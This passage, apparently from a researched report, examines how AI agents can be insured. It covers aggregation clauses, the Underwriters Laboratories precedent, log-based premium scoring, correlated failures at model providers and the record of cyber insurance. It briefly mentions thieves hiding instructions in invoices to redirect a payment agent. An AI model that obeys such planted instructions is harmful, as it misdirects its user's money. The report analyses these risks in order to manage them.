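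| The manufacturer had not updated its vendor list | The manufacturer | Covered, unless the policy excludes careless deployment |
| The model misread a digit after the manufacturer had switched off human approval | Both | Disputed |

The log has to preserve the model's settings and the exact text and documents the model received, in addition to the records of model versions, tool use and approvals that a buyer would want anyway. Without the original input, an investigator can't tell whether the model made up an account number or copied it from an incorrect record.

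An insurer may not be able to reproduce an agent's error by running the same input again. If the error occurs on average once in 1,000 attempts, the insurer would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it again. The provider may also have withdrawn the version that made the error by the time the insurer investigates.

AIUC-1 would help with part of this. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes a requirement to keep logs of an agent's processes, actions and output, where the law or contracts permit, so that someone can investigate an incident. Those logs would show what the supplier and deployer did, but they may not reveal an unannounced change that the model provider made on its own servers.

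The case in the fourth row would be difficult even with perfect records, because both causes were necessary. The policy should state whether it covers such a loss, for instance by excluding it only if the model was the main cause. It should also state who bears the loss if the records can't settle the question. Putting the insurer's usual burden of proof in writing could save the manufacturer a long dispute.

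The narrower exclusion under discussion for cyber policies would fit the insurers' worry better, because it applies only when one model's failure affects many organisations at once. But a manufacturer can't see how many other companies had the same problem, so it might learn only after making a claim that it had no cover. Leung and colleagues found no product that publicly offers to cover losses that accumulate across insurers' customers in this way.

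### One loss or many

A single policyholder can also suffer many errors from one fault. Munich Re notes that AI is systematic, meaning it repeats a mistake until someone finds and corrects it. An agent that misunderstands a vendor's invoice format may misread every invoice from that vendor, while a clerk who misreads one invoice may read the next correctly.

Whether the insurer treats these errors as one loss or many depends on the policy's aggregation clause, which combines related losses into one. The answer determines how often the deductible applies and which limit matters. Take an invented policy that covers the manufacturer's own payments, with a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit for each loss, and a $5 million limit for the year:

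| Errors, totalling $4 million | Insurer pays if they are one loss | Insurer pays if they are separate losses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 errors of $40,000 | $1 million | $0, because each is below the deductible |
| 20 errors of $200,000 | $1 million | $3 million, or $150,000 for each |

The manufacturer would want to combine the small errors and separate the large ones, and the insurer would want the opposite. When they sign the policy, neither side can know which reading will favour it, so that is the best time to agree on a definition.

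Courts have struggled with similar clauses for other disasters. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two World Trade Center towers was one event or two. Judges often consider how close together the losses were in time and place. Trout and colleagues think these tests work poorly for digital losses. An agent's 100 wrong payments could go to ten countries over three months and still come from one badly written instruction.

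They suggest that the policy specify what links the errors, such as a single faulty dataset. A clause that combined all errors by "the same model" could turn every mistake in a year into one loss, even if one was a misread invoice and another a deleted file. If the clause required identical errors, a small difference between two misread invoices could make them separate losses. A workable clause might combine errors that come from the same uncorrected fault and end the loss when the policyholder discovers the fault. The manufacturer would then have a reason to stop the agent, because later errors would fall under a new deductible or outside the policy.

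The manufacturer would also need good records to use this clause. To show that 100 wrong payments had one cause, it would need the same record of inputs, versions and settings that an insurer needs to apply the model-failure exclusion.

### The precedent of Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers have helped make a new technology safer before. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 because they were worried about fires from electrical equipment. UL wrote safety standards, tested products and certified those that passed. Trout and colleagues use UL as the main precedent for AI standards that insurers support.

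No law required manufacturers to obtain UL's mark, but insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers came to expect it. Years later, public electrical codes in the United States, Canada and Mexico required certain products to be certified by an approved body such as UL. The National Fire Protection Association, another non-profit formed by insurers, drafted those codes.

One example is the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects the kind of electrical arc that can start a fire. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and issued a standard in late 1996, and the US electrical code included a requirement for it in 1999. Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that these devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires.

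Home fires involving electrical failure fell roughly 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Trout and colleagues cite this decline as evidence that the standards save lives. The standard probably contributed, but it's unclear from these figures how much, because wiring and appliances also changed in other ways over those 23 years. Codes apply mainly to new wiring, so many older homes would not have had the device.

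Like UL, AIUC links a safety test to insurance, but AIUC is a venture-backed company that sells the insurance itself. UL was a separate body that many insurers could rely on, and it no longer depends on insurers' money. AIUC-1 would resemble UL more closely if competing insurers accepted the certificate and an outside organisation accredited the auditors.

The pace of change is a bigger difference. UL could test a few samples of a lamp and reasonably assume that the next 10,000 from the same factory would behave alike for years. An agent can change overnight when its supplier switches to a new model, rewrites its instructions or connects it to another program. If that happens the day after a quarterly test, customers could use an untested combination for three months. Unlike electrical faults, attackers also adapt to safeguards.

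The interrupter took about four years to go from investigation to electrical code. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would become about 4,000 times as long in four years. They accept that AI standards must change far faster than electrical ones, and AIUC-1 attempts this with quarterly updates. But UL's tests eventually applied to companies that had never sought its mark because courts and lawmakers adopted them, and a standard that changes every quarter gives courts and lawmakers little time to do that.

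Testing after every important change, rather than on a fixed schedule, would bring AIUC-1 closer to UL's practice. A certificate could name the model version, instructions, tools and permissions that AIUC tested, and lapse if the supplier changed any of them without a new test. Suppliers would object to repeating thousands of tests after correcting a spelling mistake, but they could run a short automatic set for minor changes and the full set for a new model or a new permission, such as sending payments.

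## Whether premiums and conditions follow the actual risk

Safety tests give a business a financial reason to improve its AI agent only if insurers charge more, impose stricter conditions or refuse cover when the results are bad. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue expect insurers to do this. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), they argue that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments, because insurers collect better information and lose money when accidents happen.

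### The case for insurers as regulators

In the condensed version of their article that the Cato Institute published, Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that government inspectors often see only a small sample of what companies do and earn nothing extra for preventing accidents. Courts see only the evidence that the parties present. But an insurer needs detailed information to set its prices, and once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer saves money on each loss it prevents. Competition gives insurers another reason to prevent losses, since an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and win customers.

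Variable premiums also have an advantage over uniform rules because they let each company choose its own controls. A regulator has to decide whether every company needs a person to approve its agent's payments, while an insurer can charge more for an agent that pays without approval. A workshop with 20 invoices a month would probably keep the approval step, but a manufacturer with 20,000 might pay the higher premium.

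Ben-Shahar and Logue take their examples from older kinds of insurance. Car insurers often gave 20% discounts for hidden transmitters that help recover stolen cars. There is also some direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers tied workers' compensation premiums to each employer's record. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, identify seven ways liability insurers regulate, including research and dealings with public regulators, so premiums are only part of the theory. Sharkey (2012), in *Insurance as Safety Regulator*, welcomed Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument but noted that some of its claims still needed empirical testing.

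Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz published the main reply in 2022. They start from moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Suppose an uninsured manufacturer watches its invoice agent closely and has a 1% chance each year of sending $400,000 to the wrong company. It buys insurance and relaxes, and the chance rises to 3%. The insurer then demands monthly checks, which lower the chance to 2%, still twice what it was without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz regard this as damage control, not regulation, and think insurers seldom achieve more.

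Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that insurers act as regulators only if there is less harm with insurance than there would be without it. Trout finds much less potential for this with small risks and product accidents, where market pressure already encourages care, than with catastrophes. A misdirected payment is a small risk by comparison, so under Trout's framework insurers have only a modest role in making an ordinary invoice agent safer. This is notable because Trout's employer sells insurance for such agents.

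For the theory to work, an insurer has to observe the risk, price it, change what the customer does and keep enough of the savings to justify the effort.

### What insurers can see

Cyber insurance is the closest test. Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's market and reviewed earlier studies. Insurers asked customers about security, but a study of 44 application forms found that they collected only "very rudimentary information" about technical systems. Large clients often skipped the form and met underwriters through a broker, and some questions went unanswered. One underwriter said a client could buy cover without naming the companies it depended on. An insurer that sold cover for AI agents this way would not know how many of its customers used the same model provider.

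Trout and colleagues suspect that underwriters already misjudge AI. They cite a Lloyd's Market Association survey in which nearly half of the respondents, 94% of them underwriters, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

The two results can both be true. The Lloyd's respondents were judging their own clients, whom they had presumably selected carefully, while Deloitte surveyed businesses in general. Trout and colleagues doubt that selection explains the whole gap, but the questions also differed. A company that uses AI only to draft letters could manage its AI risk adequately without any governance model for agents. To test the underwriters' judgement, someone would have to assess those underwriters' clients against the same definition.

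Insurers may also be asking about the wrong safeguards. Kenneally (2026), in *Artificial Insurance*, argues that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave companies exposed to significant harm from AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) describes Kenneally's later review of 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. Kenneally judged whether standard cyber controls, applied before the event, would plausibly have interrupted or materially reduced the harm. By that judgment, they would not have helped in 329 cases (92%) and would have helped in part in the other 28.

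The arithmetic is right, but the result depends largely on which incidents were sampled. Public databases of AI incidents contain many harms that nobody would expect a password check to stop, such as a lawyer's invented citation or a biased decision. They also leave out attacks that controls prevented, such as when a second login step stops a thief from taking over an invoice agent. The 357 cases are not insurance claims, and the figure does not show how many involved business agents. Kenneally's company also sells evidence to underwriters, so it benefits if they distrust their existing questionnaires. The finding does support the narrower conclusion that insurers who ask only about passwords, software updates and virus detection learn little about whether an agent will pay the right vendor.

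### From an action log to a premium

An insurer could learn much more from an agent's log than from a questionnaire. Xu and colleagues use logs to estimate the expected claim from a single job, because a model that is harmless in a test environment can cause ruinous losses in a bank. They make the estimate with fixed rules rather than another AI model, so a customer or regulator can inspect each step.

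A program first sorts the agent's actions into types such as reading, writing, paying and deleting. It then gives each action five scores: how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the job it happened, and how clearly the log would show that it caused a loss. The first score multiplies the others:

action risk = irreversibility × weighted sum of the other four scores

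Reading a file scores 0 for irreversibility, so it adds no risk of its own. A completed payment scores 0.9 and a permanent deletion scores 1.0. The weights depend on the type of work. For financial tasks, half the weight goes to how clearly the log shows the cause, because insurers and regulators will argue about who is responsible.

The risk of the whole log, R, is 60% of the average action risk plus 40% of the average for the riskiest fifth of actions. This keeps one dangerous step from disappearing among hundreds of safe ones. A standard curve then converts R into p, the chance that the job fails:

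p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R))

The last step brings in the money at stake and the terms of the policy:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here v is the strength of the evidence that the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the share of each claim that the policyholder bears. The last part is the average insurance payment for a loss S, after the deductible D and up to the limit C.

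In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then runs an update on a live database. It takes ten actions, of which only two change anything. The program edit has a risk of 0.081, and the database update, which the agent runs without a trial run, has a risk of 0.621. R is 0.29 and p is 22.1%, so the expected loss on the $29,200 at stake is $6,453. The example leaves out the policy terms, but with a $2,000 deductible and an evidence score of 0.9, the expected claim would be about $5,400.

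The proposed premium is $12,324 because it includes a charge for unusually large losses. The premium is 42% of the amount at stake in one database update, and the same paper assumes an engineer could review the update first for $80, so no sensible business would buy the insurance. Here the calculation is more useful for deciding when to stop the agent than for selling insurance.

The result also depends heavily on how many actions are counted. The riskiest fifth of ten actions is two actions, but the worked example counts only the database update. Averaging the two would reduce the expected loss to about $3,800 and the chance of failure to 13%, which is below the 15% threshold that the example uses to stop the agent.

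### How much of the gain is built in

Xu and colleagues tested their method on 25,000 simulated jobs. When every customer paid the same premium for the same product, the premium differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700. When the premium reflected the customer, the task and the log, the average difference fell to $569. Under the flat premium, customers with low-risk uses overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while those in finance received a subsidy of up to $55,000. In another simulation, the overcharged customers left and the flat premium rose towards the cost of insuring the riskiest customers.

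The simulation made the improvement easy to achieve. It gave each job a hidden chance of failure and generated the risk scores in the log from that number, with some random variation. It defined the correct price as the hidden chance multiplied by the average loss for that kind of task. The scores therefore ranked the jobs almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.948 out of a possible 1.

Most of the unfairness in the flat price also comes from differences between tasks, which an insurer can see without a log. The first two columns of figures below are the paper's assumptions. If the four kinds of task are equally common, the flat price is about $19,900 before any charge for costs or extreme losses:

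| Task | Chance of failure | Average loss after a failure | Expected loss | Flat price compared with expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 15% | $501,000 | $75,150 | $55,200 too low |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,916 | $17,000 too high |
| Web and customer support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,340 | $18,600 too high |
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | $287 | $19,600 too high |

The last column closely matches the overpayments and the subsidy that Xu and colleagues report. An insurer could correct these differences by asking on the application form what the agent does. The insurer could still use a log to tell a careful finance agent from a reckless one, but the comparison with a flat price does not measure that benefit separately.

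The score performed less well on real logs. Xu and colleagues tested whether it could identify failed tasks in 5,000 logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent tasks. Given one failed task and one successful task, the score rated the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A trained model that is harder to explain reached 68%. Failing a task is also different from causing an insured loss. In a small test on customer-service tasks, failed tasks could even score as less risky than successful ones, because some agents failed when a company policy stopped them from acting.

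The expert audit used 300 of the coding logs. Someone filled in the labels first, and a second expert accepted 295 of them unchanged. People tend to agree more when they see a suggested answer, so this is weaker support than two independent reviews. The audit file lists the reasoning behind the loss as fully acceptable in 53.7% of cases and partly acceptable in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not confirm the dollar amounts, which they based on public incidents because there is no body of claims for AI agents. They present their results as a way to compare pricing methods, not as rates an insurer could charge.

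An insurer would also have to set the premium before the job, when there is no log yet. It could use logs of earlier jobs, but a new model or a new permission might make them a poor guide. The paper suggests a running premium that changes as the agent works. In the database example, it would rise almost fourfold when the agent ran the update. A finance department would struggle to budget for that. A customer could also try to stop the agent just before a risky step and restart it at the lower price, so the contract would need to forbid this.

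The method works only for agents with a defined role. If an agent always reads invoices and pays approved vendors, an insurer can compare this month's logs with last month's. But if it can also negotiate contracts or rewrite software, it may not repeat any job often enough for the insurer to estimate the risk. Xu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents are not insurable by themselves.

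### A failure that every customer shares

Even an insurer that priced each job perfectly could be ruined by one failure at a model provider. Suppose q is the chance of such a shared failure in a given year. Let μ₁ be the average claim per policy if it happens and μ₀ the average if it does not. Xu and colleagues show that as an insurer sells more policies, the variance of its average claim approaches:

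q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The number of policies does not appear in this formula, so the insurer cannot remove the risk by selling more. Take a 1% chance of a shared failure that costs $500,000 per policy, and an expected claim of $5,000 per policy in other years:

mean claim = 0.01 × $500,000 + 0.99 × $5,000 = $9,950

standard deviation = √(0.01 × 0.99) × ($500,000 − $5,000) ≈ $49,250

The standard deviation measures how far the insurer's average claim typically strays from the mean. The next table assumes that the ordinary $5,000 reflects a separate 1% chance of a $500,000 loss at each customer:

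| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average claim, separate failures only | The same, with a possible shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $49,700 | $69,800 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $49,500 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $49,300 |

An insurer with 10,000 policies that charged $9,950 for each would collect $99.5 million a year. In 99 years out of 100 it would pay about $50 million and look very profitable. In the other year a shared failure would leave it owing $5 billion, about 50 years of premiums. The insurer could learn little about this risk from past claims, because there is a 90% chance that a decade would pass without a shared failure.

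A lower payout limit for shared failures would reduce the insurer's risk. If the insurer paid at most $100,000 per policy for these failures, the mean claim would fall to $5,950 and the standard deviation to about $9,450. But each customer would then bear the other $400,000 in the year when its model provider failed, and could expect to recover little from a supplier whose other customers had all suffered the same loss.

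Extreme losses can also ruin an insurer without a shared failure. In a separate simulation, Xu and colleagues tried a premium formula that did not charge adequately for such losses. Premiums covered claims and administrative costs in at most 4.5% of the simulated portfolios, and better information from logs did not solve the problem. Adding a full charge for the worst 5% of losses raised that share to 79.8%. At those higher premiums, however, insurance was worth buying for only about half of the simulated jobs, or two-thirds if someone could review risky actions first.

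### More incidents, but fewer per use

Premiums also have to keep up with how much a company uses its agents. Trout and colleagues report an index, built by AIUC, that compares incidents involving advanced AI with its use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold a year. Over the two years, incidents rose about fourfold and use about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80%.

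AIUC counted incidents from public databases, AI companies' safety disclosures and lawsuits, and measured use by messages, spending and the amount of text processed. The result held when AIUC left out parts of the index. But public records miss incidents that companies keep quiet or settle, and the index combines very different events, including deliberate misuse. Use is also hard to define, because many newer models produce long passages of reasoning before they answer, so the amount of text can grow faster than the number of tasks. If tasks had grown only tenfold over the two years, the decline would be 60% instead of 80%. Trout and colleagues accept that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. AIUC also has an interest in showing that agents are becoming insurable.

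Even if the decline is real, an insurer that charged each company a flat premium would have faced about four times as many incidents with no extra income. Trout and colleagues therefore want premiums to follow use. Income would then rise as use grows, but the amount of text an agent processes is a poor guide to its potential losses, just as the fees that set liability caps are. Trout and colleagues also believe the worst losses are growing, from a chatbot's mistaken refund promise in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An incident count treats these cases as equal unless they are weighted by cost.

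### Whether insurers change what customers do

A premium can be accurate without preventing anything. When Xu and colleagues applied different policies to 1,000 real coding logs, changing the price alone left the losses as they were. They then simulated a review whenever the expected saving was greater than the cost of the review:

| Rule for stopping the agent | Jobs stopped | Average of the worst 5% of losses |
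|---|---|---|
| Review when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |
| Stop every use of a dangerous tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow the recommendation of a panel of AI models | 51.3% | About $3,100 |

The first rule cut the average of the worst losses by an estimated 72%. The logs recorded finished work, so nobody stopped an agent, and the researchers had to assume how much of each loss a review would prevent. The experiment is good evidence that selective review can save labour, but the 72% depends on reviewers catching the errors, and an employee who releases hundreds of payments an hour would miss many of them.

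Cyber insurers have had years to influence real customers, and their early record was poor. A 2019 study by Sasha Romanosky and other researchers examined 235 sets of documents that insurers had filed with American regulators. Woods and Moore report that it found 45% of the pricing formulas ignored the customer's security. Under those formulas, a company that improved its defences would have paid the same premium.

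The discounts that existed were usually too small to matter. The underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed judged a client's security as a whole and could not put a value on an individual control. One said that keeping good logs would not earn a discount of 10%. Most controls cost far more than they saved in premiums, so companies mainly got discounts for measures they had already taken. A 10% discount on a $20,000 premium, for example, would save $2,000, which would not pay for an employee to approve an agent's payments.

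Insurers also seldom enforced security conditions after selling a policy. In the best-known exception, Columbia Casualty refused to pay Cottage Health System because Cottage had left factory settings unchanged and used software that no longer received security updates, contrary to its application. Woods and Moore note that many in the market thought a good broker would have negotiated those terms out of the policy. Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more from broad cover than from a cheaper policy with strict conditions. Some brokers sent clients to the insurers that asked the fewest questions.

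Insurers became stricter after a surge in ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Premiums rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and Trout and colleagues say insurers have since converged on minimum controls such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. They think insurers could have spread this control earlier if they had faced less competition for customers. This partly supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's theory, because insurers changed their customers' behaviour, but only after heavy losses had made cover scarce.

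It is harder to establish whether the required controls reduced claims. The insurer Coalition introduced its research on this under the heading "Cyber risk science is hard" in a presentation published by the NAIC (2024), the association of American insurance regulators. One difficulty is that the companies facing the most attacks often buy the most protection, so a simple comparison can make an effective control look useless.

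Woods and Moore wrote that security vendors, unlike the makers of fire doors, had been unable to show that their products reduced losses. They added that a company can easily configure a control badly, and that insurers find controls expensive to monitor. An insurer therefore learns little about how well a control works from a customer's statement that it has one.

In theory, insurance could also make security worse. In the economic model of *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017), even when premiums are actuarially fair, insured companies invest less in security overall, which attracts more attackers. The model would apply to thieves who hide instructions in invoices, but less well to an agent that confuses two vendors, because that error involves no attacker who could respond to lower spending.

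The Geneva Association (2026), a research body funded by insurers, still calls cyber insurance an "under-realised" governance mechanism, although insurers have sold it for more than 20 years.

### Who keeps the savings

When a loss is prevented, the insurer saves only the share it would have paid. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance covers 28% of an insured company's losses in an average breach. Suppose a new safeguard would prevent $100,000 of expected losses at such a company. The insurer would save $28,000. Cyber insurers on average pass half of their business to reinsurers, and an insurer that did so would keep $14,000 of that saving, so it could not profitably offer a discount larger than $14,000. The customer would save the other $72,000, so it already has a much stronger reason than its insurer to want the safeguard. Woods and Moore make the same point more generally,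 asking why insurers would add much to the incentives that companies already have.

Insurers can capture more of the benefit when one customer's safeguard protects others. If a software company's agent catches a false invoice and warns other companies' agents, an insurer that covers many of those companies saves on all of them. But a competing insurer's customers would benefit too, even though that insurer paid nothing. A customer may also switch insurers at the end of the year and take its improved agent with it.

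An insurer can profit from greater danger. *The Dark Side of Insurance* gives the example of ransom payments, which help hackers finance more attacks and so increase demand for cyber insurance. The article also raises the concern that insurers might lobby to keep risks high. There is no evidence that insurers of AI agents have done this, and a sudden rise in claims would hurt them before they could raise premiums. Over several years, however, an insurer can earn more from a large risk that it prices correctly than from one that has almost disappeared.

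Some insurers avoid the problem by refusing to cover the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) says insurers are regulating AI by excluding it from coverage instead of setting safety standards. It also says that for many American businesses, an activity without insurance is effectively prohibited. That claim is too strong for an invoice agent, since general liability policies never covered its mistaken payments and companies use such agents anyway. But an exclusion might well stop a company from letting an agent direct visitors around dangerous machinery.

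In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that insurance written for AI will grow, developing much as cyber insurance did. They call cyber insurance a thriving business worth $16.6 billion in the United States alone, though Trout and colleagues give about the same figure for the whole world. Their prediction of growth is consistent with Abraham's earlier scepticism, because a market can grow by compensating more losses without preventing any.

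The best precedent for prevention comes from anaesthesia. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began to pool confidential records of closed claims and used them to write safer procedures. Trout and colleagues report that insurers then cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who followed the procedures. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 by the 1990s, though better monitoring equipment also became available in those years, so the pooled records don't account for the whole decline. Because the work was shared, no single insurer had to pay for research that would also help its rivals, a problem that held back cyber insurance.

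Cyber insurers formed a comparable data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. Insurers of AI agents have less reason to wait, because records of how often a model invents answers seldom help attackers and lose much of their commercial value within months, as new models replace old ones. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared database that records each incident's cause, cost and underlying model. An insurer could use it to check whether payment limits on agents lead to smaller claims, and set its discounts accordingly.
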